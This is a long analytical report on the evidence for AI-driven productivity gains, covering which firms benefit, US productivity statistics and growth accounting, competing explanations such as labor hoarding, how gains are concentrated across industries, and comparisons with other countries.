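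Kikuchi's own quarterly results suggest the opposite. Adopters' return on equity was falling relative to similar banks before they first mentioned AI, then jumped in the quarter when they did. Under a second method, which does not correct for self-selection, AI users earned slightly higher returns. Return on equity measures profit, so none of these figures show whether bank employees produced more.

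### Which firms gain most?

Larger firms gain more in most of these studies. In Europe, medium-sized and large firms accounted for most of the gains. Larger firms there were also more likely to use AI: 45 percent of those with more than 250 employees did, compared with 24 percent of those with 10 to 49. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives at larger UK firms expected bigger productivity gains, after accounting for industry, pay and other differences.

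In the United States, large firms' expected advantage comes from employing fewer people. The table shows the effects of AI that executives in Baslandze and colleagues' study forecast for 2026.

| Average expected effect in 2026 | Fewer than 500 employees | 500 employees or more |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Employment | +0.1% | −0.7% |
| Revenue per employee | +1.6% | +2.4% |

Large and small firms expect the same increase in revenue, so the gap in revenue per employee comes almost entirely from job cuts that large firms expect and small firms do not. In the previous year, by contrast, executives at large firms reported that AI had raised revenue by 1.0 percent, compared with 0.5 percent at small firms.

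The median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026. That was $357 per employee, compared with $258 at the median large firm, so small firms are not obviously spending too little to become more productive. Across the whole sample, the median AI budget was $35,000, but a few very large budgets raised the average to $8.3 million. Heavy use is also rare in the euro area. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports on a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms, in which around 70 percent used AI but only 7 percent described their use as significant.

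Firms that employ skilled, well-paid staff also report more benefit. In the UK survey, the average gain over three years was 0.8 percent in information and communications and 0.5 percent in professional and scientific services, compared with 0.29 percent across all four countries. Work in these industries also most resembles the tasks that LLMs do well. When Baslandze and colleagues asked US executives which roles AI would replace or enhance, the executives mentioned replacement twice as often as enhancement for office and administrative support, but enhancement about seven times as often as replacement for managers.

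This pattern differs from the early experiments, in which less skilled workers usually gained the most. Both findings can be true, because an LLM may help a beginner more than an expert at the same task, while firms with many experts have more tasks that suit an LLM and are better at reorganizing their work to use it.

AI seems to raise productivity more in firms that also invest in training, software and data. In Aldasoro and colleagues' study, each extra percentage point of spending on staff training made AI's effect on productivity 5.9 percent larger, and each extra point on software and data made it 2.4 percent larger. AI would then widen the productivity lead of firms that already spend heavily on both.

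Babina's results are less discouraging for firms that start behind. On a University of Maryland page about the research, Babina writes that the gains were especially strong at companies that began with less organization capital, which may have had more to fix. But these were public companies able to hire AI specialists, so the result may not apply to a family-owned shop.

Buying AI also carries a risk that average productivity gains don't show. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a survey of research on AI in organizations, lists a study of French firms in 2019 in which AI use made productivity growth more volatile, mainly among firms that bought AI instead of developing it. LLMs were not yet in common use, but firms now normally buy them instead of developing their own.

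A randomized trial with 515 startups suggests that how a firm uses AI matters more than whether it has access. Buteau's *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* describes the trial, which took place in a three-month program for fast-growing young companies. Some founders received guidance on looking for uses of AI across the whole business and reorganizing operations around it. Their firms found more uses, completed more tasks, won more customers and earned nearly twice as much revenue as the others, while needing less outside money.

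The researchers assigned the guidance at random, so better-run startups could not opt into it. The trial is therefore stronger causal evidence than any of the studies of company accounts. But revenue at a young company can double from a very low base, and a startup has few old routines to change. The same reorganization would be much slower and more expensive at an established firm with thousands of employees.

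## Has US productivity growth risen, and is AI the reason?

US productivity growth has risen. Since early 2023, output per hour has grown by about 2.5 percent a year, one percentage point faster than the average for 2005 to 2022. AI has probably contributed to the rise, but growth had already picked up before ChatGPT appeared, and in growth accounting, better technology explains only a small part of the rise.

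### How fast productivity has grown

Quarterly productivity growth has swung widely. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annualized rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, 1.6 percent in the fourth, 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 2.1 percent in the second and 3.6 percent in the third. These figures are provisional. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 percent, but by November 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) listed it at 2.1 percent.

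Productivity growth over four quarters was 2.2 percent in the September release and 2.1 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the third quarter. It did not rise despite the strong new quarter, because the even stronger third quarter of 2025 had dropped out of the comparison. Manufacturing output per hour rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the latest quarter, Newsroom America reports.

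By calendar year, productivity fell 1.5 percent in 2022, then rose 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reported growth of 2.7 percent for 2024, which later revisions raised to 3.0 percent.

The fall in 2022 makes the choice of starting year unusually important, as the table shows.

| Period | Average annual growth in output per hour |
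|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% |
| 2021–2025 | 1.4% |
| 2022–2025 | 2.4% |

US productivity growth looks strong when measured from 2022, but no better than before the pandemic when measured from 2021. Businesses hired heavily in 2022, when hours rose 4.0 percent and output only 2.5 percent, so productivity started 2023 from a low base. The fairest comparison is between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025, because both periods begin just before a recession and include the recovery from it. Productivity grew 2.2 percent a year in the later period, 0.7 percentage point faster than in the earlier one, but this only returned growth to its average since 1947.

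### Where the growth came from

In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), Huiyu Li of the San Francisco Fed uses a slightly broader measure that includes farms. Li compares the recent period with the two before it and breaks the growth into its components.

| Percentage points a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
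| Utilization-adjusted TFP | about 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | about 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| *of which capital and utilization* | | about 0.7 | 1.3 |

Capital deepening and fuller use of existing staff and equipment, shown together in the last row, account for about 0.6 point of the 1-point rise since 2005–2022. TFP accounts for 0.2 point, and changes in the skill and experience of the workforce account for the rest. TFP contributed about 60 percent of the growth in output per hour during the boom of 1996 to 2004, but has contributed less than 30 percent since 2023.

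Knowing how the 1.3 points divide between capital and utilization would help in predicting future growth. A new server can keep producing for several years, but a factory that has gone from three quarters of capacity to full capacity can't repeat that gain.

Most of the TFP growth also seems to have come early in the period. The adjusted series averaged 0.7 percent growth a year over the whole period but fell 0.4 percent in the four quarters to mid-2026, so it must have grown a little more than 1 percent a year before that. TFP therefore stopped growing in the same year that AI use at work was spreading and deepening. One weak year proves little, but an AI boom should have the opposite effect.

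TFP figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics are more encouraging. They show growth of 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Growth averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6 percent from 2007 to 2019. But these figures are not adjusted for changes in utilization, and they end in 2025, before the weak first half of 2026.

The choice of dates also affects how large the older boom looks. The bureau reports TFP growth of 0.9 percent a year for 1990–2000 and 1.3 percent for 2000–2007, both well below Li's 2 percent for the computer boom. The bureau's periods follow business cycles, so they split the boom in two and average the first half with the slow early 1990s. Someone who compares today's TFP growth with the bureau's figure for the 1990s could conclude that a new boom has already arrived, whereas a comparison using Li's dates suggests that it hasn't.

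The San Francisco Fed's statistical model of high-growth and low-growth periods also gives no clear answer. With data through the end of 2025, it puts the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period at 57 percent using labor productivity, but only 21 percent using TFP. The economists who ran the model take some encouragement from the 1990s, when labor productivity also began to grow faster than TFP around the middle of 1996. Businesses that expect a boom invest first, so capital deepening can come before the wider gains. But those gains may not follow, and one earlier episode can't show which outcome is more likely.

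### The case that AI is already visible

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped develop the J-curve theory, argued in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity takeoff had become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) explains his reasoning. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, but output was still growing, and forecasters expected GDP growth of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. If fewer people had produced the same output, each must have produced more. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade, and concluded that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase".

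The next month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2 percent, lower than Brynjolfsson's estimate. Reuters reported on March 24 that the bureau had revised this to 2.1 percent. Brynjolfsson's estimate is closer to the four-quarter rate for the end of 2025, which was first put at 2.8 percent and then revised to 2.5 percent. The annual figure compares the average of all four quarters with the average for the year before, so it gives less weight to a surge late in the year. By either measure, productivity grew faster than 1.4 percent, so the overestimate does not undermine the claim that growth had picked up.

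The argument that AI caused the rise is weaker. The cut of 403,000 jobs equals about a quarter of a percent of US employment, so it could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Slow hiring also has explanations other than AI. Li notes that the unemployment rate has hardly moved since late 2024 even as job growth declined, which suggests that the supply of workers and the demand for them slowed together. If AI had been replacing workers on a large scale while the supply of workers kept growing as before, unemployment should have risen.

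Brynjolfsson acknowledged that most businesses still used AI only minimally, and that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth. The next three quarters did not confirm one, as the four-quarter growth rate drifted down from 2.5 percent at the end of 2025 to 2.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, though growth in the latest quarter alone was strong.

Other economists changed their minds in March. Imas had written that the gains found in studies of individual workers were not yet showing up in national statistics. After the March 5 release, which revised productivity upward, he wrote that he saw signs of gains from AI in the new data. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, had also been skeptical and came to agree with Brynjolfsson. Furman noted that productivity was 2.2 percent higher than the Congressional Budget Office had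 forecast in January 2020, and that it had grown faster since late 2019 than in any other business cycle since 1973 except the dot-com era.

Those comparisons show that productivity has exceeded expectations, but not why. The 2.2 percent lead built up over six years, which is less than 0.4 point a year, and part of it predates generative AI. Furman also relied on the growing number of business studies, but most executives in the large four-country survey reported no effect on productivity so far. Within three weeks of the release that persuaded Imas and Furman, the bureau cut its estimate of productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8 to 1.8 percent.

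Some industry data support them. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows productivity growing much faster in the information sector than in the economy as a whole. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the agency that calculates GDP, also finds in its main model that AI raises productivity, though the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. But Li finds that the industries using AI most do not generally contribute more to national growth than they did before the pandemic.

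### Growth picked up before AI use was large

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board reviewed the evidence and conclude that AI's effects on national productivity have been small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

The official averages support them on timing. Productivity grew 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025 and about 2.4 percent a year in the second half of that period, so it must have grown about 2.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2022. Generative AI can't have contributed much to that earlier growth, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Growth was 1.5 percent a year before the pandemic, so more than half of the rise to 2.4 percent came before ChatGPT.

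The year-by-year pattern also gives little support to the AI explanation. Productivity grew fastest in 2024, when people used generative AI in only about 4 percent of working hours. By the second quarter of 2026 they used it in more than 6 percent, but productivity growth in the first half of that year averaged only about 1.5 percent at an annual rate.

Productivity growth rose before AI arrived, but AI could still have kept it high. The pandemic may have given productivity a temporary boost that faded by 2023, just as AI began to contribute. National totals can't rule this out. But it would require two separate causes of similar size, one ending about when the other began, and nobody has identified the pandemic effect well enough to show that it ended.

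Research and development, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts as capital, is one possible explanation for the early pickup. Its contribution to capital growth rose from 0.5 percentage point in 2019 to 0.8 point in 2023. Capital's share of income is about 40 percent, so the increase would add only about 0.1 point to productivity growth. Most of the early pickup remains unexplained.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful link between the two across the economy. Neither group is pessimistic about the technology itself, and Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting effects are likely. They say growth could rise further as companies finish more data centers and workers learn to use AI better. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the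 AI Revolution*, also expects AI to raise productivity growth eventually, and predicts businesses will be eager to announce it when their investments pay off.

### Were firms letting go of surplus workers?

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers an alternative explanation in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Luck argues that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, a practice economists call labor hoarding, because they expected demand to recover soon and wanted to avoid rehiring. When firms later reduced this surplus, output per hour rose without any new technology.

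Suppose a warehouse needs 95 workers to handle its orders but employs 100. If it doesn't replace the next five who leave, output per worker rises by about 5 percent. The gain lasts if the warehouse keeps its staff at 95, but it happens only once, and productivity growth then returns to its old rate.

Luck finds that productivity growth rose from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Output grew at about the same pace in both periods, while annual growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. Capital also grew more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with firms investing heavily in technology to replace workers.

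Luck tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. If AI let firms do the same work with fewer people, growth in hours worked should have slowed most in the most exposed industries. None of the six measures predicted where that growth slowed after 2022, or which industries' productivity growth accelerated through 2024, the latest year with detailed industry data.

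Luck then found that the extent to which each industry had held on to surplus workers through 2021 was a statistically significant predictor of where hours slowed. The relationship remained strong when Luck added each AI measure to the regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the other constant. The AI measures still did not predict where hours slowed.

These results are good evidence that AI had not reshaped whole industries by 2024. They don't rule out smaller effects, as Luck acknowledges, and they predate the wide use of coding agents. Measures of exposure are also imprecise, as Bick and colleagues' comparison showed, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

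The evidence for hoarding is weaker than the evidence against a large AI effect. Luck's main result links hoarding to slower growth in an industry's hours, but hours can slow along with output, without any gain in productivity. Measurement error could also produce this pattern. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would appear to have hoarded workers then and shed them later, when the error disappeared.

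A bigger problem is that the effects of labor hoarding should roughly cancel out over a full business cycle, because productivity falls when firms keep extra workers and recovers when they let them go. If hoarding were the explanation, productivity should have grown about as fast from 2019 to 2025 as it did before the pandemic, but it grew 0.7 percentage points a year faster. In 2022, when firms were supposedly overstaffed, productivity was about 1.5 percent higher than if it had grown 1.5 percent a year from 2019. Hoarding might explain why growth was faster after 2022 than in the three years before, but it can't explain why growth in both periods was faster than in the decade before the pandemic.

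Luck's explanation and that of Carollo and colleagues work better together than either does alone. If underlying growth was a steady 2.2 percent from 2019, and overstaffing left productivity about half a percent below normal in 2022, recovering that half percent over the next three years would raise growth to about 2.4 percent, which is what happened. This account doesn't require AI, but it doesn't explain the 2.2 percent rate.

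Luck also contrasts the present with the late 1990s, when output grew about 5 percent a year, compared with a norm of 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. Luck argues that falling hours drive productivity growth today, as they did after the financial crisis. But in the official annual figures, hours rose 1.1 percent in 2023, were flat in 2024 and rose 0.4 percent in 2025.

Comparing output growth is also biased against the present, because hours grew by 1.7 percent a year in the 1990s. If hours grow by 0.4 percent a year, even a repeat of the boom's 3.3 percent productivity growth would raise output by only 3.7 percent a year. Slow output growth is therefore weak evidence against a technology boom when the labor supply is growing slowly.

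The federal budget depends on whether the faster growth lasts. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began including a productivity gain from AI in its main forecast. It estimates that each 0.1 percentage point of annual productivity growth changes the ten-year deficit by roughly $300 billion. Luck estimates that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over the decade if the part of the acceleration that came from slower growth in hours worked disappeared, and $1.1 trillion more if half of it did.

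### Does investment in AI count as an AI gain?

If capital deepening explains much of the recent growth, there is a reasonable case for crediting AI with that part as well, since companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI equipment. Growth accounting separates capital from technology, but companies buy AI servers only because LLMs exist. Without LLMs, much of the investment would not have happened, and output per hour would probably be lower.

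However, the official data show little sign of this through 2025. Capital grew 2.7 percent in both 2024 and 2025, slightly faster than the 2007–2019 average of 2.4 percent but slower than the 3.0 percent of 2019. With capital's share at about 40 percent, the extra 0.3 point of capital growth from all kinds of investment, including AI, added only about 0.1 point a year to growth in output per hour.

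Capital per hour worked grew 2.7 percent in 2024, compared with an average of 1.8 percent a year in 2007–2019. Most of that difference arose because hours worked stopped growing.

The detailed figures, which end in 2024, also show no surge in computer capital. The contribution of information-processing equipment to capital growth fell from about 0.5 percentage point in 2022 to 0.3 point in 2024, and packaged software's contribution barely changed. Data centers have expanded a great deal since then, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 may look quite different. The bureau's first estimate for 2025 used six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90, so it may not have captured this expansion well.

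Even when AI capital raises output per hour, some of the extra output goes to replacing equipment as it wears out. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of data center chips that last five years and add $300 million a year to GDP. The company has to set aside $200 million a year to replace them, so the country gains only $100 million a year, but output per hour includes the full $300 million. This difference matters more for AI than for most earlier investment booms because chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings.

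AI investment can therefore fairly count as part of AI's effect on national output per hour, minus whatever companies would have bought instead, but it is not evidence that people who use LLMs have become more productive. The gain from fuller utilization should not count as an effect of AI, even if data center orders keep some factories busy, because the gain will disappear when those orders stop.

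### How much of the pickup could AI explain?

An extra percentage point of productivity growth a year since early 2023 adds up to about 3.3 percent more output per hour by mid-2026. If all the time that workers report saving with AI became output, it would explain a little over half of that gain. If only half of it did, AI would explain a little over a quarter.

The TFP figures suggest the lower end of that range. Saved time rarely reduces recorded hours, so any extra output from it appears as TFP. If all the saved time had become output, TFP would have risen by about 1.8 percent. But utilization-adjusted TFP has grown only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than in 2005–2022, which adds up to about 0.7 percent. Either most of the saved time did not become output, or the statistics miss some of the gain because they leave out some investment, or other sources of TFP growth weakened as AI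 arrived.

These figures are too uncertain to show which explanation is right. If annual TFP growth typically varies by about 1 point around its trend, an average over three and a quarter years has a standard error of more than half a point. The measured rise of 0.2 point is therefore compatible with AI having added nothing, or half a point a year. Based on the workers' reports, the small rise in TFP and the slight increase in capital growth, a reasonable guess is that AI has added 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even that would be a large effect so early on for a technology that most firms did not report using.

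## How widely are productivity gains spread across industries and countries?

Since 2022, a few industries have produced most of the growth in US productivity. The information sector has less than 2 percent of jobs but probably accounted for between a third and a half of that growth in the latest year. Industries that use more AI tend to grow faster, but most of them already did before ChatGPT appeared. Comparing the US with other countries provides a rough check on the American evidence, since firms there can buy the same models.

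### How an industry adds to national growth

An industry's effect on national productivity depends on how fast its own productivity grows and how large it is:

contribution ≈ industry's share of total output × growth in its output per worker

The information sector includes software, publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. In October 2026 the St. Louis Fed reported that output per worker in the sector had risen 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter, compared with 2.17 percent for the whole economy. The sector employs 1.8 percent of workers, but in early 2024 they produced an average of about $585,000 each a year, four times the national average of $143,000.

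In a country of 1,000 workers with the same proportions, 18 information workers would produce $10.5 million of the $143 million total output, or 7.3 percent. If their number stayed the same and their output rose 13.7 percent, total output would rise by $1.4 million, or about 1 percent, which is nearly half of the national growth of 2.17 percent.

The 7.3 percent share is probably too high, because the official figures value output at the prices of an earlier year, when software and computing cost more relative to other things. The table therefore includes a more cautious share of 5 percent. It also shows the result of weighting by jobs, which is close to Syverson's method.

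| Weight given to information | Its contribution to national growth | Implied growth in the rest of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (share of jobs) | 0.25 point | 2.0% |
| 5% (cautious share of output) | 0.7 point | 1.6% |
| 7.3% (share of output at older prices) | 1.0 point | 1.3% |

Output shares are the better weights for explaining GDP, because 1 percent more output from an industry that produces 7 percent of GDP adds 0.07 percent to GDP, however few people work there. Weighting by jobs or hours gives productivity growth in the average worker's industry, which is a better guide to how many people work in industries where productivity is rising.

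Output shares leave out the effect of workers changing industries. If the information sector cut 2 percent of its staff and those workers found jobs of average productivity elsewhere, each worker's output would fall from $585,000 to $143,000. National productivity would fall by about 0.1 percent, offsetting part of the sector's contribution.

Much of that contribution also continues a longer trend. Output per worker in the information sector grew 7.68 percent a year from 2010 to 2026, compared with a national average of 1.22 percent. The sector's extra 6 points of growth in the latest year accounted for 0.3 to 0.4 point of a national acceleration of just under 1 point.

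### A faster but narrower pickup

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), compared industries' contributions to national productivity growth in 2010–2019 with those from mid-2022 to mid-2025, weighting each industry by its share of value added. It found that growth had risen from 1.2 to 2.5 percent a year, but that a smaller part of the economy had produced it.

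When industries are ranked by their contribution to productivity growth, from lowest to highest, the running total for the period after 2022 stays negative until it covers about 64 percent of the economy's value added.

In the Kansas City Fed's data, productivity gains and losses canceled out across 64 percent of the economy, so productivity did not fall in all of that share. In the other 36 percent, productivity grew by about 7 percent a year on average. For example, suppose productivity in five industries of equal size grows by −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 percent, so that national growth is 1 percent. Adding the industries in that order, the running total falls to −0.8 point after two and returns to zero only after four, or 80 percent of the economy, even though productivity grew in three of the five.

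The comparison probably exaggerates how much growth has narrowed, because the later period covers 11 quarters of growth and the earlier one covers 39. Temporary disturbances, such as a strike or a bad estimate, can distort an industry's average more over the shorter period. If they are independent from one quarter to the next, their combined effect on the average is typically nearly twice as large. That alone would spread the industry averages further apart and make growth look more concentrated.

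Retail trade, information, professional and technical services, and real estate and rental contributed the most to productivity gains in both periods, and their contributions nearly doubled on average. The contributions of mining and nondurable manufacturing rose from small or negative to clearly positive.

Some details fit an AI explanation. Within the information sector, the gains shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications toward publishing and data processing. Within professional services, they were largest in computer systems design and a group of miscellaneous services. But one would not expect LLMs to matter first in retail, mining and manufacturing.

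### Firms that sell AI and firms that use it

Some of the information sector's growth comes from selling AI, which can raise the sector's output per worker even if its customers don't work faster. But companies in the sector also employ some of the heaviest users of AI, including programmers with coding agents, and the official figures combine the two effects.

In 2024 the sector's output rose 4.1 percent, its labor input fell 0.9 percent and its capital rose 6.5 percent, according to *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Output per unit of labor therefore rose about 5 percent, but total factor productivity (TFP) rose only 0.8 percent. Most of the gain in output per unit of labor came from extra capital and from goods and services bought from other industries, as one would expect of a sector building data centers.

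The table uses more detailed figures from BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) to compare software companies with industries that sell little or no AI. Most of the long-run averages start in 1987.

| Industry | Growth in output per hour, 2025 | Long-run annual average |
|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | 12.9% | 9.7% |
| Line-haul railroads | 11.3% | 3.3% |
| Newspaper publishers | 4.4% | −0.2% |
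| Commercial banking | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Engineering services | −0.2% | 1.1% |
| Wired telecommunications | −10.8% | 2.7% |

Software publishers' usual growth rate accounts for three quarters of their productivity growth in 2025. Banks and engineering firms both belong to sectors that use a lot of AI, but banks beat their average growth by 0.6 percentage point while engineering firms fell short of theirs. Railroad productivity grew almost as fast as that of software companies because output rose 2.3 percent while hours fell 8 percent. Newspapers produced less than in 2024, but their productivity rose because they cut hours even faster.

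BLS stopped publishing productivity figures for accounting and payroll firms in August 2026, after changes in its source data. Accounting would have been a good test of whether gains have spread beyond companies that sell AI, because LLMs suit much of the work and accountants rarely sell AI.

Sales of AI can't explain the whole national pickup in productivity growth, because growth also rose outside the information sector. If that sector accounts for between 5 and 7.3 percent of output, output per worker in the rest of the economy grew by 1.3 to 1.6 percent in the latest year, compared with an average of 0.7 to 0.9 percent a year since 2010. These figures do not show whether AI caused the increase.

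### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

The Kansas City Fed compared each industry's productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025 with the share of its firms that used AI. On average, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the adoption rate was 10 percentage points higher. Differences in adoption accounted for 19 percent of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

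AI is very unlikely to have caused a difference that large. On average, about 6 percent of firms used AI during those months, according to the narrower question the Census Bureau asked at the time. If the relationship were causal, AI would have added about 1.2 percentage points a year to national growth, roughly half of the total, when people used generative AI in about 4 percent of working hours. More likely, some industries with high adoption, such as information, have always grown quickly.

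Çakır Melek and Miller also compared adoption with the change in each industry's contribution since the 2010s, which removes such long-standing differences. Adoption explained only about 3 percent of the variation in that change. Manufacturing's contribution rose by more than information's, although fewer manufacturers used AI. This comparison is the better test of whether AI caused the pickup, but an industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its productivity growth, so even a large improvement in a small industry has little effect on the measure.

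Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group makes a similar comparison over a longer period, between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. Sectors that used more AI had larger increases in their contributions, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. When retail was excluded, the relationship was more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance.

Retail is an outlier because its productivity accelerated a lot even though few retailers use AI. Syverson acknowledges that leaving retail out puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice". Retail is also a large sector that became more productive for reasons other than AI, as other sectors may have, so the result with retail included deserves more weight.

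At the Federal Reserve Board, Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect.

| Exposure to AI | Industries |
|---|---|
| High | Information, finance, professional and business services |
| Medium | Wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing, education and health services |
| Low | Utilities, construction, leisure and hospitality, transportation and warehousing |

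Productivity has grown faster in the high-exposure group, but growth in all three groups has been fairly steady over time. A widening gap in growth rates would be early evidence of an AI effect, but none had clearly appeared by July 2026. Luck at CSIS and Li at the San Francisco Fed likewise found no general link between AI and the recent productivity pickup across industries. However, a productivity jump in the information sector alone may not stand out in data for a broad group, because the sector employs few people compared with professional and business services.

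### A comparison within industries

A study from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates GDP, compares the same industry in different states and finds a more positive result. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, uses Gallup surveys from 2025 and early 2026 to measure how many workers in each state and industry often used AI, then looks at output and employment from 2016 to 2024.

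Their method would compare, for example, finance in Texas with finance in Ohio. It removes lasting differences between the two, along with anything that affected finance nationwide in a given year. Output grew faster after 2020 in places where more workers now use AI. The researchers did not find the same pattern when they instead used the Census Bureau's national adoption rate for each industry.

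The study offers less evidence on productivity than on growth. In an article on the research, Makridis writes that each extra percentage point in the share of frequent AI users was associated with 0.1 to 0.2 percent more output and 0.2 to 0.4 percent more employment. Taken at face value, those figures mean that output per worker was no higher where frequent AI use was more common, and may have been lower. The employment estimate is imprecise, so the true effect on output per worker could be positive.

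The timing is also a problem, because the study measures AI use after the growth that AI might explain, and the stronger growth began before ChatGPT. Fast-growing local industries may simply have adopted AI sooner. Makridis and colleagues describe their estimates as descriptive, not causal.

### Why the methods disagree

Most of the disagreement disappears once the studies are sorted by what they compare with AI use.

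| Study | Outcome compared with AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas City Fed | Productivity growth, late 2023 to mid-2025 | Moderate positive link |
| Kansas City Fed | Change in contribution since the 2010s | Almost no link |
| Syverson | Change in contribution, 2007–19 to 2019–25 | Positive link, but possibly chance |
| Soto and colleagues | Growth by exposure group over time | Exposed industries faster, gap steady |
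| Makridis and colleagues | Output in the same industry across states | Positive link after 2020 |

Comparisons of growth rates show a positive link with AI use because the industries that use it most were already growing quickly. Comparisons of changes in growth mostly show little link. They also rely on only about 20 broad sectors, so one sector, such as retail, can determine the result. The state data contain many more observations, but AI use in those data is associated with bigger industries, not clearly with more productive ones.

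Industry data can also attribute productivity gains to the wrong industries. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that industries with more AI charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labor and materials. If official price indexes miss some of the price reduction, they understate the supplier's output. They also understate how much customers bought from the supplier, which inflates the customers' value added. The gain then appears in the customers' industries, which may use no AI.

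### The latest official TFP figures

Total factor productivity rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service's *BLS Issues Report on Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries 2025* (2026), which summarizes the November release. A year earlier, BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) had reported growth in 13 of 21. That count included manufacturing as a whole and also durable and nondurable goods manufacturing separately. Counting manufacturing only once gives 12 of 19.

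So TFP growth became less widespread in a year when AI use at work was spreading. The leading industries also changed. In 2024, TFP rose 6.0 percent in retail and fell 1.2 percent in wholesale trade, but wholesale trade ranked first in 2025. Output per hour that year rose 4.4 percent in wholesale trade and 2.9 percent in retail, according to BLS's *Productivity News Releases*. If a new technology were driving these gains, the same industries would probably lead for more than a year.

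Longer averages are more encouraging. TFP contributed 0.3 percentage point a year more to private business output growth in 2019–2024 than in 2007–2019, and professional and technical services, where AI use is high, accounted for 0.2 point of that increase. But three of the five years of growth in the later period came before ChatGPT. When 2024 is compared with 2019 alone, the gain comes from goods producers, whose TFP contribution rose from −0.4 to 0.2 point, while that of service industries fell from 0.9 to 0.7 point.

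### Have other countries become more productive?

Firms in London, Frankfurt and Seoul can use the same models as firms in New York. If access to LLMs were enough to raise national productivity, productivity growth should have picked up wherever people use them widely. A pickup only in the United States would suggest a cause specific to that country, such as the AI industry's own sales, better use of the technology or factors unrelated to AI.

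Output per hour in the United Kingdom grew 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 2.1 percent for US nonfarm businesses. Britain does not have an AI industry on the American scale, so a year of good productivity growth does not require one. However, falling hours accounted for part of the British gain, and a single year is not enough to show that the trend has changed. The similar growth rates also don't show that AI was responsible in either country.

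In Britain's public services, use of generative AI has outpaced measured productivity gains. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, reports that the share of British respondents using generative AI rose from 22 percent in 2023 to 55 percent. British public-sector productivity grew 1.4 percent in 2023 but remained about 4 percent below its pre-pandemic level. Most of the increase in AI use came after that year, so the shortfall is weak evidence against productivity gains from AI. In the European Union, 65 percent of public employees in the survey used generative AI, but only 19 percent said their organization had adopted AI. Many of the users were presumably using it on their own, without the reorganization that larger gains seem to need.

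South Korean workers took up generative AI early. In mid-2025, 51.8 percent of those surveyed by Suh and Oh used it for work, compared with 41 percent of American workers in November 2025. Use was highest among people in their twenties and thirties, people with high incomes, and professionals, managers and office staff. If productivity gains depended only on the share of workers using AI, South Korea's should have been at least as large as those of the United States.

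These surveys measure use, not output per hour, so they don't show whether the euro area or South Korea has become more productive since 2022. They do suggest that if either has fallen behind, a shortage of users is unlikely to be the reason. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI raised firms' productivity in the European Union, but most of their data came from before LLMs were common at work.

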